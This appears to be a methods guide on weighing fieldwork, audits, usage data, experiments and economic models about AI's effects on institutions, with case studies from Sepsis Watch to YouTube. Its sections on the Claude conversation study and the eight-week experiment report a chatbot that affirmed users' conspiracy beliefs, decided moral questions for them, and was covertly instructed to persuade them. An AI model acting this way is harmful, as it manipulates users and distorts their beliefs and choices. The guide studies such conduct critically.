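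One early worry was that staff would ignore the system's alerts. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that nurses had dismissed 63.4 per cent of the alerts from an earlier warning system. Having a nurse telephone the physician made the warning harder to dismiss, but it reversed the usual chain of command. The nurses often did not know the physicians they were calling and had not seen the patients. Many physicians saw individual emergencies and not the hospital's statistics, so they did not regard sepsis as a pressing problem. Some found the calls a nuisance. The nurses learned to cover several patients in one call and to call when the department was quiet. Elish and Watkins call such efforts repair work, because they mend routines and relationships that a new technology has broken. They found that others often overlooked or undervalued this work.

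Hospital managers told the researchers that care had improved dramatically. But according to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the cause was the app or the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis in the physicians' minds. Accuracy tests of the model cannot separate these two causes, and neither can a trial that compares the whole package with ordinary care, because the calls are part of the package. A trial would need a third group in which nurses make reminder calls without the model. The fieldwork did not settle the matter, but without it few people would have known that the calls might explain the improvement. A hospital that bought the software but left out the nurses might get much less benefit.

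The study is short, at thirty hours, which is less than a working week. Elish had independent funding but also co-authored the development team's paper. Such closeness gives good access but may encourage a sympathetic reading. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with another 15 physicians and nurses, but several of them had also worked on the tool. The need for repair may also have little to do with AI. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, by Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, describes breakdown and repair as a constant feature of digital technology.

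The study is mainly relevant to one part of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, the claim that AI makes institutions need people less. At Duke, the tool gave nurses more work, and the hospital relied on their tact as well as their time. This is some evidence against the idea that AI simply replaces workers, but the tool could only produce a risk score and could not make the telephone call itself.

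### Generative AI in welfare and social work

In Finland, Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto spent nearly a year and a half following a team of public-sector innovators who were building an assistant, based on a large language model, for the specialists who handle benefit claims. These specialists rely on a large amount of scattered guidance that keeps changing. The University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, which announced the study in 2026, reports that the project continued even though the tool repeatedly fell short on accuracy, precision and consistency. The announcement doesn't give the number of informants.

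Choroszewicz and Rannisto identified nine justifications that kept it going. Five were about the tool, which would supposedly be efficient, save money, improve employees' well-being, make decisions fairer and be desirable in itself. The other four were about the way of working, and presented speed, boldness and experimentation as good and setbacks as steps in learning. When the promises could not be met, the team said success or failure depended on the claims specialists' skills and enthusiasm and on the organisation's willingness to change. The innovators, not the specialists, kept authority over the tool's design.

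Here each failure became a reason for more testing, which is a possible mechanism for system-level harm. Many people assume that a public body would instead drop an AI system that works badly. The team may have been right to persist, since early versions of software often do improve. One way to judge this is to check whether the team had named, in advance, a result that would make it stop, because otherwise no amount of failure could have counted against the project.

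The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, covered more places in less depth. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities who had used AI transcription tools, and senior staff who buy and evaluate the tools (Browne Jacobson, *AI transcription in social work records*, 2026). The interviews ran from spring to autumn 2025 in England and Scotland (CASCAIDr, 2026). Many social workers were enthusiastic about the time they saved, but the institute found that nobody was fully assessing risks such as bias and invented content (Local Government Lawyer, *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*). The social workers accepted full responsibility for the tools' output but disagreed widely about its reliability. The institute warns of new ways for official records to misrepresent people's experiences (quoted in Probation Institute, *Scribe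 and Prejudice*).

This interview study can show how social workers describe their checking, but not how carefully they check. All 39 had used the tools, so the sample leaves out anyone who had refused to. Researchers at the University of Oxford designed a study of similar tools in general practice that partly addresses these limitations by combining observation and interviews with a comparison between doctors' own notes and the AI versions of the same consultations.

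### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, not machine learning. Computers matched tax records with benefit records and applied a fixed calculation. The case is still relevant to claims about AI because it shows in unusual detail what can happen when a state automates decisions about its citizens and does not listen to them.

The Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That averages roughly A$4,000 each. In August 2022 the government set up a Royal Commission, an inquiry with powers to compel evidence. The commission received over 958,000 government documents and held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

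The fault lay in a rule called income averaging. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided annual income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. For example, a person might earn $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. Averaging gives an income of $1,000 for every fortnight, including those 13. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight (a simplified rule), the scheme calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people with a constant income, which people on benefits are unlikely to have.

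The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe a debt. This often required old payslips, since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. People who could not find the documents, or who never saw the letter, could end up with a debt based on the average.

Officials had plenty of warning. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, warned about averaging in 2017 and recalls thinking "they can't possibly have done that" (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*). Oversight agencies held several inquiries, and tribunal members struck down debts based on averages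 in many individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that none of this ended the scheme. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

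A better computer system would probably have avoided the averaging error, but the reversed burden of proof would do harm with any system that makes mistakes. It could do more harm with a complex model, because a recipient can check a division by 26 but not the workings of a neural network.

### Choosing a case that tests a general claim

A single well-chosen case can be strong evidence for or against a general claim, although it cannot show what usually happens. The political scientist Harry Eckstein explained why in the 1970s. A claim is seriously weakened if it fails in a "most-likely" case, where conditions favour it so strongly that it should hold there if it holds anywhere. In a "least-likely" case, conditions are so unfavourable that the claim gains strong support if it still holds.

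Australia took more than four years to correct Robodebt, even though quick correction was about as likely there as anywhere. The country has independent courts, a free press, an ombudsman and a tribunal for benefit disputes, and the averaging behind the scheme is easy to understand. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the commission also criticised the ombudsman's office and the information commissioner's office. The case does not show that correction always fails, but it gives good reason not to assume that democratic institutions will quickly correct harmful automation in countries with weaker courts or for systems that are harder to understand.

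Sepsis Watch was similarly a most-likely case for the claim that good AI fits easily into existing work. Duke's clinicians led the project, designed the tool for their own hospital and consulted the staff from the start. If it still needed so much repair work, a hospital that buys a ready-made product should expect to need some too. This inference depends on the two hospitals being otherwise alike. Staff who have since grown used to AI might also need less persuading.

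Whether the label fits a case also depends on the claim being tested. Robodebt would be a poor test of the claim that automated welfare systems usually cause harm, since people study it because it went wrong. A researcher who picks only disasters will find that every automated system in the sample caused harm, even if most such systems don't.

### The extended case method

The sociologist Michael Burawoy starts from an existing theory, rather than from field notes as in grounded theory, and looks for something the theory cannot explain. He set out this approach most fully in *The Extended Case Method* (1998). Because the purpose is to improve the theory, it does not matter much whether the site is typical.

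The method extends a study in four ways. The researcher takes part in the setting instead of only watching it, and stays long enough, or visits enough places, to see how events develop. They then trace local events to outside forces such as markets and government policy, and revise the theory so that it covers the anomaly as well as what it explained before. Burawoy's example came from Zambia's copper mines after independence, where he worked in the industry's personnel research unit. The official policy was to replace white managers with Zambians, yet the colour bar kept moving upwards so that no white employee had to take orders from a black one. Burawoy explained this by the interests of the mining companies, the white managers and the new government, not by anything peculiar to one mine.

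The Finnish benefits project could serve as an anomaly in the same way. A simple theory of organisations predicts that they abandon tools that do not work. The organisation in this case did not, so the theory needs an addition, perhaps that organisations keep a failing tool when outside pressure rewards them for having AI. The revised theory predicts that similar projects without such pressure will end sooner. The original study cannot test this, so a second researcher would have to study those projects. Critics of the method object that a determined theorist can revise a theory to fit almost any anomaly, and a revision that predicts nothing new deserves little credit.

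### Process tracing

Process tracing tests an explanation of a single case. The researcher lists the steps by which the cause would have produced the outcome, works out what evidence each step would have left, does the same for the rival explanations, and only then looks for that evidence.

Suppose a benefits office keeps using an AI tool that makes many errors. An analyst wants to test the claim that managers are deliberately shielding the project against two rival explanations: they do not know about the errors, or they expect to fix them soon. Before looking at any documents, the analyst gives the claim a probability of 30 per cent. The analyst then searches the office's email for a message in which a manager tells a colleague to leave the error rate out of a report. Few people put such an instruction in writing, so the chance of finding one is only 20 per cent even if the claim is true,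 and 2 per cent if it is false.

Finding the message has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.02, or 10. The prior odds of 3 to 7 become 30 to 7, a probability of about 81 per cent. If a proper search finds nothing, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.98, or about 0.82, and the probability falls only to about 26 per cent. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera used the term "smoking gun" for this kind of test, which strongly supports a claim if passed but only slightly weakens it if failed.

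Van Evera's hoop test works the other way round, because the evidence is something the claim almost requires. Managers could hardly shield a project from bad error figures that they had never received. Suppose the chance that they received the figures is 95 per cent if the claim is true and 50 per cent if it is false. Proof that they did would raise the claim's probability from 30 to only 45 per cent, but proof that they did not would lower it to about 4 per cent. It therefore makes sense to run a quick hoop test before spending months looking for a smoking gun.

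The result depends on how much of the email archive the analyst can search. With access to half of it, the chances of finding the message might drop to 10 and 1 per cent, and finding nothing would lower the probability to 28 per cent instead of 26. The Royal Commission could demand documents from the government, but most researchers get only what an organisation chooses to release, so they should conclude very little from a missing document. They also should not count the same evidence twice. Five emails from one thread may be hardly stronger evidence than the first alone, and an official's later memory of the thread may add nothing.

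### Discovery and frequency

Small field studies are good at detecting a practice but bad at measuring how common it is. If one nurse in ten uses a workaround, and a researcher interviews 27 randomly chosen nurses who answer frankly, there is about a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁷) that at least one will report it. But if three of the 27 report it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all nurses who use it runs from about 2 to 29 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger still, because informants are rarely a random sample.

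Fieldwork can show that a mechanism exists, how people work around a system or resist it, and what harm is missing from official figures. In Robodebt, false debts were recorded as money owed to the state, and the harm became clear only when people described what had happened to them. Fieldwork cannot measure the total effect on an economy, because nurses in one hospital may lose hours that physicians gain, and one firm's losses may be another's profits. Interviews with employers about hiring have the same limitation.

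Researchers also cannot do fieldwork in a situation that does not exist yet, such as a state that needs no human workers. The closest substitute is a place where part of the condition already holds, such as an agency that has automated nearly all its decisions. But the agency's officials and their families still live among people who work.

### The charge of anecdote

Ethnographers argue that people repeat anecdotes because they are striking, while field notes also record uneventful days and cases that do not fit the pattern. For studies that looked for such cases, this is a good answer to the economists and engineers who sometimes dismiss ethnography as a collection of anecdotes.

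Another reply is that ethnographers generalise to explanations rather than to populations. The sociologist Mario Luis Small has argued that qualitative researchers should stop imitating surveys and treat each interview as a further test of an idea, much as a laboratory treats each experiment. That works for a claim such as "reversing the burden of proof hides errors from officials", but not for a claim about what happens in most cases.

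Ethnographers also point out that any count depends on what researchers choose to count. Alcaras and Ricci note that most estimates of AI's effect on jobs treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks, usually drawn from a catalogue of about 19,000. The estimates largely leave out unwritten knowledge and coordination with colleagues, so they may measure the wrong thing precisely. This criticism is fair, but it does not make ethnographies any better at measuring the labour market.

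People's jobs affect which evidence persuades them. Elish found that hospital administrators trusted statistics, while front-line clinicians found individual patients' cases more convincing. Readers who dislike one kind of evidence should consider whether their own job influences that reaction before calling the evidence weak.

Important weaknesses usually show in the methods section, which should explain why the researchers chose the site and who refused to take part. A study of how AI affects clerks is weak if it relies on interviews with their managers, however many it includes, or if every quotation supports the same conclusion. The number of hours spent on fieldwork matters more than the dates it spans. Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen (2026) studied an AI tool for brain scans in a Danish hospital between 2019 and 2024, but with only six interviews and about 60 hours of observation, or about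 an hour a month. They call their fieldwork "rapid", and it may be enough for a pilot project, but not for conclusions about how a profession changed over five years. The wording of the conclusions also matters. "Workers increasingly trust AI" is a claim about how many people trust it and how that has changed, and one visit to one office cannot support either part.

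## Using audits, usage data and experiments with users

Researchers can rarely learn from fieldwork how common a practice is, so those who need to know use audits, usage data and experiments. People often use evidence about what a system does to support claims about how it changes its users.

### What each audit design holds constant

Many auditors use test accounts, also called sock puppets. They program a browser to behave like a person and record what the platform shows it. The auditor decides what the account has watched, where it is and what it clicks next, and can change one of these while holding the others constant. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, ran the browsers on machines inside the country and set the language to Kyrgyz. It used each account only once so that videos from one run could not affect the recommendations in the next.

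*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) audited YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign, using accounts with no history. Each account opened a random video, let autoplay choose the next four and recorded the recommendations beside each one. An audit like this measures what YouTube offers a new user, but it can't show what YouTube offers someone with years of viewing history or whether a person would click on the recommendations.

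In a paired test, the auditor submits two inputs that differ in only one respect, such as the same CV under two names. If a hiring tool consistently scores one name lower, the name must be the reason. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) applied similar logic to test accounts. For each account, the study started a fresh browser profile, played a sports video, visited 20 news articles from one political or misinformation category and then returned to YouTube's homepage. If recommendations differ systematically between accounts used to visit different articles, the articles are the likely cause. A paired test can show that a system treats two cases differently, but not how often such cases arise or what people do with the output.

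Auditors with access to internal records, such as a company's logs, can see what happened to real users, including rare cases that a test account would probably never meet, but they don't hold conditions constant. Most outsiders have to rely on the company's account of what the records contain. Researchers can instead ask users to donate their own data. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study in which 347 TikTok users did this, though people who volunteer their data may not be typical.

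All these findings can go out of date because companies keep changing their systems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found that their results were hard to reproduce and did not stay valid for long.

### Did YouTube radicalise its viewers?

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's recommendation system promoted increasingly extreme videos because they kept people watching. For this to radicalise a population, YouTube must offer people more extreme videos than they would otherwise find, people must watch them, and watching must change their views. Most of the research on these steps is now dated, but researchers have tested few other claims about algorithms and society in so many different ways.

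Early audits examined what YouTube recommended. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) studied 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than two million recommendations. They found that recommendations made it easy to move between two groups of channels that critics regarded as gateways to the far right, but that far-right videos could be reached only through recommended channels, not recommended videos. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) reports that two other audits, using accounts with no viewing history, found that about 5 and 16 per cent of recommendation paths led from moderate to extreme channels. It argues that such figures are probably too low, because these accounts don't capture how watching a video leads YouTube to recommend more like it. But Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019), as summarised in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production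 and Consumption Dynamics* (2026), found that the algorithm favoured mainstream media over fringe channels.

YouTube changed its recommendation system in 2019 and announced that people were spending 50 per cent less time on "borderline" videos it had recommended. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, noted that nobody had independently checked this with data on viewers' behaviour. They recruited 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension and collected data for a median of 133 days in 2020. The extension recorded what people watched and what YouTube recommended beside it. Using other researchers' lists, they labelled some channels "extremist", such as those of white supremacists, and others "alternative", meaning they present discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

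Only 15 per cent of participants watched any video from an alternative channel and 6 per cent any from an extremist one. Chen and colleagues then counted "rabbit holes" by adding one condition at a time:

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It led to a more extreme type of channel than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
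| They did not subscribe to the recommended channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

These results are compatible with the audits. When someone was already watching an alternative video, 48 per cent of the recommendations beside it were for more alternative videos, so a test account trained on such videos would be shown many more. But few people watched them, and 0.6 per cent of participants accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on extremist channels. Researchers use the term "amplification paradox" for the finding that the system promotes extreme content in audits but most real users rarely watch it.

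Rare events can still involve many people. YouTube has over 250 million users in the United States, so if the 3 per cent applied to all of them, about 7.5 million would have fallen into a rabbit hole by the strictest definition. Chen and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound and add that the people most open to such videos may have been radicalised before 2019.

Neither audits nor viewing records show what people would have watched without recommendations. Suppose a test account copies a person's YouTube history, then follows the site's recommendations and ends up with videos that average 0.10 on a scale where zero is neutral and higher numbers are further right. If that person went on to choose videos averaging 0.20, the recommendations were more moderate than the person's own choices, though an auditor who saw only the test account's results might call them biased.

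*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared the videos people chose on YouTube with those they would have seen by following its recommendations. The study used the viewing histories of 125 people, most of them consumers of far-right videos, from a US panel of 87,988. For each person, four logged-in test accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had chosen. For their next 60 videos, the second account followed the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third a random one from the sidebar, and the fourth a random one from the homepage.

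On average, the accounts that followed recommendations saw videos that were less partisan than those seen by the account that followed the person. The gap was small for centrist viewers and larger for people who watched more far-right videos. In a second experiment, accounts switched from far-right to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost vanished from the sidebar, though a few remained on the homepage after 90.

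This is good evidence that, after 2019, recommendations were not pushing people further right from one video to the next. It is much weaker evidence about how people came to like far-right videos, because past recommendations may have shaped the histories the accounts copied. The experiment also cannot detect any effect on the videos people make. If YouTube's system had rewarded angry videos for years and creators had responded by making more of them, all four accounts would have drawn on the same angrier supply. No one can repeat the experiment on the system Tufekci criticised, because it no longer exists.

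Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether watching recommended videos changes people's views. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, they report four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that mimicked YouTube. Varying how partisan the recommendations were had little effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the result is evidence against rapid conversion but weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

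Together, these studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations were radicalising large numbers of ordinary viewers after 2019. Whether they did so earlier is unknown. Recent audits mostly address narrower questions, about one country's news or the effect of web tracking, which are easier to answer before the system changes again.

### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

Chatbot conversations are private, so researchers depend even more on company records to learn how people use chatbots. The largest published study of disempowerment in such records is *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026). A team of four led by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025.

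They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so the study mainly measures the potential for each of these:

- Reality distortion potential means that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. In severe cases, Claude agreed that ordinary events were proof of a conspiracy against the user.
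- Value judgement distortion potential means that the user lets Claude decide what is right or wrong, for example by accepting its verdict that a partner is "toxic".
- Action distortion potential means that the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

To protect privacy, Claude models classified the conversations instead of people. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe rating was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe ratings for the other two kinds of potential were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations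 about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of software conversations, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

Sharma's team also looked for signs that the potential had become actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent, signs that a user had acted out of line with their values. Some users, for example, sent messages that Claude had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements. These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot, and people who still hold a false belief don't regret it. But a high rating for potential does not by itself prove harm, just as a patient who relies on a doctor is at risk of bad advice but may well get good advice.

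Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so the team studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the highest-risk topics, so a shift in what people discussed cannot fully explain the increase. Claude's behaviour may have changed when new models came out, or people may have grown more willing to confide in it. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary errors to complain about, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the ratings. The data cannot separate these explanations, and they do not establish that the share rose among all conversations.

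Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation, which is a problem if developers train models on such ratings. The team tested this with one of the preference models that Anthropic uses to score possible answers during training. On 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, choosing the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much. User ratings were above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or judgement.

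Anthropic used its own models to study its own product, and outsiders cannot read the conversations. The unflattering results make deliberate concealment less likely, but the company still controlled the data. Two of the study's four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, worked outside Anthropic, but both helped write the paper that introduced gradual disempowerment. The team published its rating prompts, so other AI companies could run the same analysis.

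The accuracy of the ratings is another weakness. More than 95 per cent were within one severity level of a human's rating, but by this standard "moderate" and "severe" count as agreement. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when events are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is severe, and the model flags all of these but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of the flagged conversations are false alarms.

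### How a rate of one in a thousand scales

Even at a rate of one in 1,000, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 100,000 such conversations daily. At the measured rate of 0.076 per cent, it would have 76,000.

The number of people affected is much harder to work out, because it depends on how these conversations are spread among users. Suppose everyone has one conversation a day, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of being of this kind. The probability that a person has at least one such conversation in a year is then 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31 per cent. If the overall rate were the same but 1 per cent of users had all of these conversations, each of those users would have about 36 a year. That would be a serious problem for a small minority rather than a mild risk to nearly a third of users.

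*Who's in Charge?* cannot distinguish these cases, because the team analysed each conversation separately and did not follow users over time. The YouTube viewing data suggest that concentration among a few users is plausible, as does the finding that disempowerment potential was higher among users who were vulnerable or dependent on Claude. Anthropic could check this by counting flagged conversations per account.

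### From conversations to institutions

Even an exact count of affected people would not show that people are losing influence over institutions. Sharma's team suggest that the two could be connected if AI shifts what teams of people and AI express as these teams displace unaided people. More of the work that matters economically and culturally may then drift away from human values. But they acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. For example, a factory could replace a worker whose beliefs are accurate and whose choices are authentic.

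The effect of these distortions on an institution depends heavily on whether they point in the same direction. Suppose 10,000 people send a government agency comments on a plan to clear a forest, evenly divided for and against. AI drafts misstate the position of 1,000 of them. If the errors fall equally on both sides, the agency still receives 5,000 comments for the plan and 5,000 against. If every error turns an opponent into a supporter, it receives 6,000 for and 4,000 against. Errors that lean the same way because they come from one widely used model could therefore affect an institution more than a larger number of unrelated errors.

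Researchers could test this directly by asking a random sample of people who submitted comments what they think of the plan, without AI help, and comparing their answers with what they sent. They would then need to find out whether the agency's decisions follow the comments, since at many agencies they may not. Chat transcripts alone don't allow this comparison, so the Claude study supports claims about individual users much better than claims about states or economies.

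Incident databases collect reports about AI from many companies, which might make them a better place to look for harm to institutions than one company's chat logs. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from two of these databases. Most of the incidents harmed people who had not been using the AI system themselves, such as victims of impersonation. A company would struggle to find these people in its chat logs.

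However, both databases define an incident as a single event, so a slow decline in demand for human artists would not count as one. The databases also depend on what people notice and publicise. Li and colleagues coded some unclear cases by imagining the worst plausible outcome. Readers cannot turn the counts into rates without knowing how much people use the systems. If reports double while use triples, the rate of reported incidents falls by a third.

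Medicine's adverse event databases capture more than the AI databases do, partly because, as Weidinger and colleagues note, health providers and manufacturers have a duty to report. Mandatory reporting would improve the AI databases too, but they would still miss harms that nobody recognises as incidents.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argues back

Persuasion is one way a chatbot could affect politics without replacing anyone's work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real donations. But the experimenters arranged the conversations, and Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was no evidence of similar effects outside studies.

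A week later came a direct test. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with web search, voice and other standard features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups:

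- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

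The researchers chose UBI because few people have firm opinions about it and because it fits into conversations about money and jobs. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for all three groups, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end. The covert chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4 per cent of its conversations.

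Covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations on a three-question scale, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When Velez and colleagues treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a yes/no vote, covert persuasion moved it by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The rarity of the arguments explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met at least one argument against their view by 51 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those people, it averaged about 0.07 standard deviations per person (0.034 / 0.51), still far below 0.36. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. More frequent or forceful arguments might work better, but people would be more likely to notice them. People in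 the covert group already rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

Some features of the experiment, including an unfamiliar issue and payments for using the chatbot, probably made persuasion easier than it would be in an election. Others made it harder. The instructions were deliberately restrained, participants knew they might encounter persuasive material, and the experiment only instructed the model to persuade, whereas a determined company could train one to do so. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about one cautious method of covert persuasion and weaker evidence about other methods.

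### Statistical power and what a null result can miss

A null result is a finding of no statistically significant effect. Its value as evidence depends on the study's statistical power, the probability that the study would detect an effect of a given size if that effect were real. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80 per cent.

An experiment with two groups of 1,600 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 5 percentage points on a yes/no question on which opinion is evenly split. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,600), or about 1.77 points. By the usual convention, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 3.5 points. If the true effect were exactly 3.5 points, the estimate would fall below that threshold half the time. For the estimate to exceed it 80 per cent of the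 time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

An experiment with over 3,000 people can easily miss an effect of 1 or 2 points. Detecting an effect of 1 point would take about 39,200 people in each group, four times as many as detecting an effect of 2 points.

Velez and colleagues improved on this by adjusting for participants' prior views of UBI. This gave a standard error of 1.36 points on the yes/no question, small enough to detect an effect of about 3.8 points with 80 per cent power. Their estimate of 1 point was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). The scale made from three questions was more sensitive, and the small effect on it was just significant in a one-sided test, which checks for change only in the predicted direction. It is therefore more accurate to say that covert persuasion had a very small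 effect than that it had none.

A very small effect can matter if it reaches everyone. In an election with 10 million voters, a shift of 1 percentage point is 100,000 votes, although this assumes that every voter uses the same chatbot with the same instructions and responds as the participants did.

Small effects may also accumulate. If every eight weeks of covert persuasion added 0.034 standard deviations and none faded, the total after a year would be about 0.22. If half the accumulated effect faded every eight weeks, the total would never exceed about 0.07. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, which favours the lower figure. But the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up because the first effect was so small, so the experiment cannot show how long the effect lasts.

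Effects on a whole society are the hardest to detect with experiments, because experiments compare groups within the same society. If AI made all news blander or all politicians more cautious, both groups would experience the change and the experiment would show no difference between them. Researchers can detect some shared effects by assigning whole schools or towns instead of individuals. This is expensive, and an experiment with 40 towns may have little statistical power even if thousands of people live in each.

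A null result can still be strong evidence against a large effect, though it is weaker evidence against a small one. On the yes/no question, if eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 5 points, the experiment would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of missing it. If there were no effect, the chance of finding no significant shift in the predicted direction would be 97.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.04 / 0.975, so the null result lowers the probability of a claim that started at 50 per cent to about 4 per cent. For a claimed effect of 1 point, the chance of missing it is 89 per cent, and the same result lowers the probability only from 50 to 48 per cent.

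Someone who still expects a large effect after such a result could argue that the effect takes years to appear or requires a more forceful chatbot. Either may be true, but they should then say how large an effect they expect, how soon, and in whom.

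## Using economic models

Experiments cannot test AI that does not exist yet, so claims about its effect on pay depend largely on economic models. The first step in evaluating a model is to find its assumptions, including those that look harmless. It then helps to work through the derivation with simple numbers, change the least certain inputs and list what the model leaves out.

Restrepo's result that the labour share tends to zero is a good starting point because it needs few assumptions and a reader can check most of it by hand.

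### Restrepo's premises

Restrepo begins with a list of every kind of work that produces something of value. For each kind, he writes α for the amount of compute needed to replace one unit of a person's work. If no computer can do the work, α is infinite.

Restrepo's first premise is that α eventually becomes finite for all work, which is how he defines AGI, though some tasks may still be too expensive to automate. The premise covers physical work, since computers can control machines, and even work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy. He asks whether people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI system matched the best therapists in the world, knew its patients perfectly and never got tired. If they wouldn't, enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, and α is large but finite.

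The second premise is that compute grows without limit. The world's computers could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ at the time of the paper. Restrepo cites an estimate that the figure could eventually reach 10⁵⁴.

The set-up includes two more assumptions. Markets are competitive, so workers and owners of compute each earn what they add to output. Production also has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

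Restrepo then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work is essential for growth. Unless the economy keeps doing more of it, either growth stops or the value of an extra unit rises without limit. He suggests food, energy, science and national security as examples. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. His examples include crafts, hospitality, judicial work and possibly academic economics.

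### How output becomes additive

Suppose people still produced all the food while computers did everything else. The number of farmers would stay the same as the rest of the economy grew, so food would become relatively scarcer and its price would keep rising. Eventually food would cost more than the compute needed to produce it by machine, and someone would automate it. The same reasoning applies to every bottleneck. Supplementary work can remain unautomated because its price may never rise that far.

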